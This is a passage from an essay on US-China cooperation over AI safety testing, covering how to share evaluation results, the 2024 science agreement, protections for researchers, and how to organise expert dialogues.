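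The results themselves can still do harm. Detailed scores would show a developer which abilities to improve. A public warning about an open-weight model would show a terrorist which file to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Sending results abroad might also break Chinese secrecy law or expose the sender to an inquiry. It would be safer for named officials to exchange broad grades, such as "below the danger level" or "above it", and to decide together what to publish. Scientists would learn less from a grade than from the full results, but both governments would learn what they most want to know, which is whether a model is above the danger level.

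The exercise could fail at any of these steps, so it would be sensible to rehearse it first on a less sensitive subject, such as whether models give reliable medical advice in English and Chinese. That test would use the same protocol, software and statistics. It would also need speakers of both languages, so each side would contribute something the other could not easily replace.

### The 2024 science agreement

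The two governments already have a general agreement on scientific cooperation, but it is of little use for AI. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and it lapsed in August 2024 while officials negotiated new terms. That December they extended it for five years from the date of the lapse. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) reports that the new version covers subjects such as climate, geology and influenza data and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

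CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by two China specialists at the Washington think tank, describes three further changes the United States sought. The agreement now covers only work between the governments, while earlier versions also encouraged cooperation between universities. It also requires more data sharing and states that neither country "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" participating scientists or stop them from leaving.

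The last of these, the promise about arbitrary detention, is what AI safety researchers would want, given China's travel limits and anti-espionage law. However, it applies only to activities under the agreement, so an American who flew to Shanghai to discuss AI tests could not rely on it. The two governments could write the same promise into the rules for their AI dialogue. This would require little of them, although the protection would depend on what each side considers arbitrary.

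Supporters of the US-China science and technology agreement point to results such as a long joint study that helped prevent millions of birth defects. Critics also have serious examples. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) recounts that China reportedly withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines. In 2017, US officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to joint projects from which the United States had gained no commercial benefit.

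The patents are less relevant to AI safety, since a test of a model's dangers rarely produces anything to sell. The withheld strains are more relevant, because a partner might share results from joint tests while they were harmless, then withhold one that revealed a serious danger. That is another reason to prefer models that each side can test for itself.

### Would safeguards make researchers willing to take part?

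The Quincy Institute has proposed the most detailed system for protecting legitimate contact. It would sort research subjects into green, amber and red. Scientists could collaborate freely on green subjects, which might include AI ethics. Amber subjects, perhaps including general optimisation methods, would need precautions, and work on red ones, perhaps including the use of AI to choose military targets, would be forbidden. Before starting a project, scientists would record it in a secure government register, along with its funders, partners and expected results. Independent reviewers would have about two weeks to check amber papers for sensitive details. Honest mistakes would bring administrative penalties, and only the most serious and deliberate violations would go to prosecutors.

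The plan builds on the 2024 agreement, which is a weakness where AI is concerned. Sorting research by subject still improves on the current lists, which sort it by institution. A sceptic could object that the amber category resembles the case-by-case safeguards that the NSF tried and then abandoned. Nobody has shown that universities would apply such safeguards better the second time, though the proposal gives reviewers clearer rules and a deadline.

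The register is harder to judge. The Quincy Institute expects critics to call it a map for foreign spies, and answers that it would be classified. But American security agencies would help review the projects, so a scientist of Chinese descent who remembers the NIH letters might see the register as a list of future suspects. A colleague in Beijing might not want to be on it either. It would protect people only if registration counted in their favour, for example by ruling out a later charge that they had hidden the project.

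Evidence from other sciences suggests that clear rules would help. Many scientists gave up lawful work because they feared making mistakes on forms, and a short list of permitted activities would ease some of that fear. The list would have to stay fixed for the life of a project, unlike the Pentagon's lists, which can be used against researchers for papers they wrote before a list came out.

Written legal assurance has a mixed record. The State Department's 1994 letter allowed the nuclear exchange with China to begin but could not protect it from Congress. Timing also matters. If energy officials had told Gang Chen in writing, when he applied, that he need not list his Chinese activities, prosecutors might never have charged him. An AI researcher would need a written assurance from each agency that could later object, and Chinese participants would need an equivalent from their own authorities.

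Universities could also make an inquiry less damaging to the person under investigation, which would help even while the rules remain vague. The professor in the earlier example put the chance of an inquiry at 1 in 100 and its cost at 80 points, so she gave up a paper worth half a point to her. If her university promised to keep her paid, in her laboratory and in charge of her students until investigators found real wrongdoing, the cost might fall to 20 points. Her expected loss would then be

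0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points

and she would write the paper. The university would be taking on some risk itself, because a guilty professor would stay in place for longer. It could limit that risk by restricting access to sensitive material without banning the person from campus.

An invitation from one institution to another should also protect a visitor better than a private one, because it shows that someone in authority knew about the visit and gives the employer a reason to defend the visitor. It does not guarantee protection. MIT had a formal agreement with the university in Shenzhen, but that university's money was still part of the case against Chen.

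*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that expert dialogues have funders without a political side, a fairly neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland, and participants from other countries. It anticipated much of what has happened since, warning that outsiders might accuse participants of improperly engaging with adversaries and that officials might see a meeting as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. It also suggests rules against sharing technical details, which would reduce leaks but make a dialogue less useful to people trying to work out why two tests gave different results.

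Recent events show the limits of neutral arrangements. NeurIPS remained subject to American sanctions law even after choosing Australia as a location, so the host organisation's nationality can matter more than where the meeting is held. Neutral funding has also drawn suspicion, with critics of American campaigns against data centres objecting to Swiss and British donors. An international scientific body that publishes its accounts would probably be the best choice, although a determined critic could still find something in the accounts to object to.

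The hardest choice is between privacy and openness. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to keep confidential who said what, and perhaps who came, so that people can speak frankly. That would especially help Chinese scientists, who cannot safely criticise their government in public. But American prosecutors brought charges of concealment after 2018, and a secret guest list would look bad if it leaked. Publishing everything can also draw attacks, as Senator Sanders's livestreamed panel did.

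Organisers could instead publish the agenda, the funders and any agreed statement, but leave out individual remarks. Before travelling, participants would tell their employers and any funding agencies about the meeting. Critics could still object to their going, but could not fairly accuse them of hiding it.
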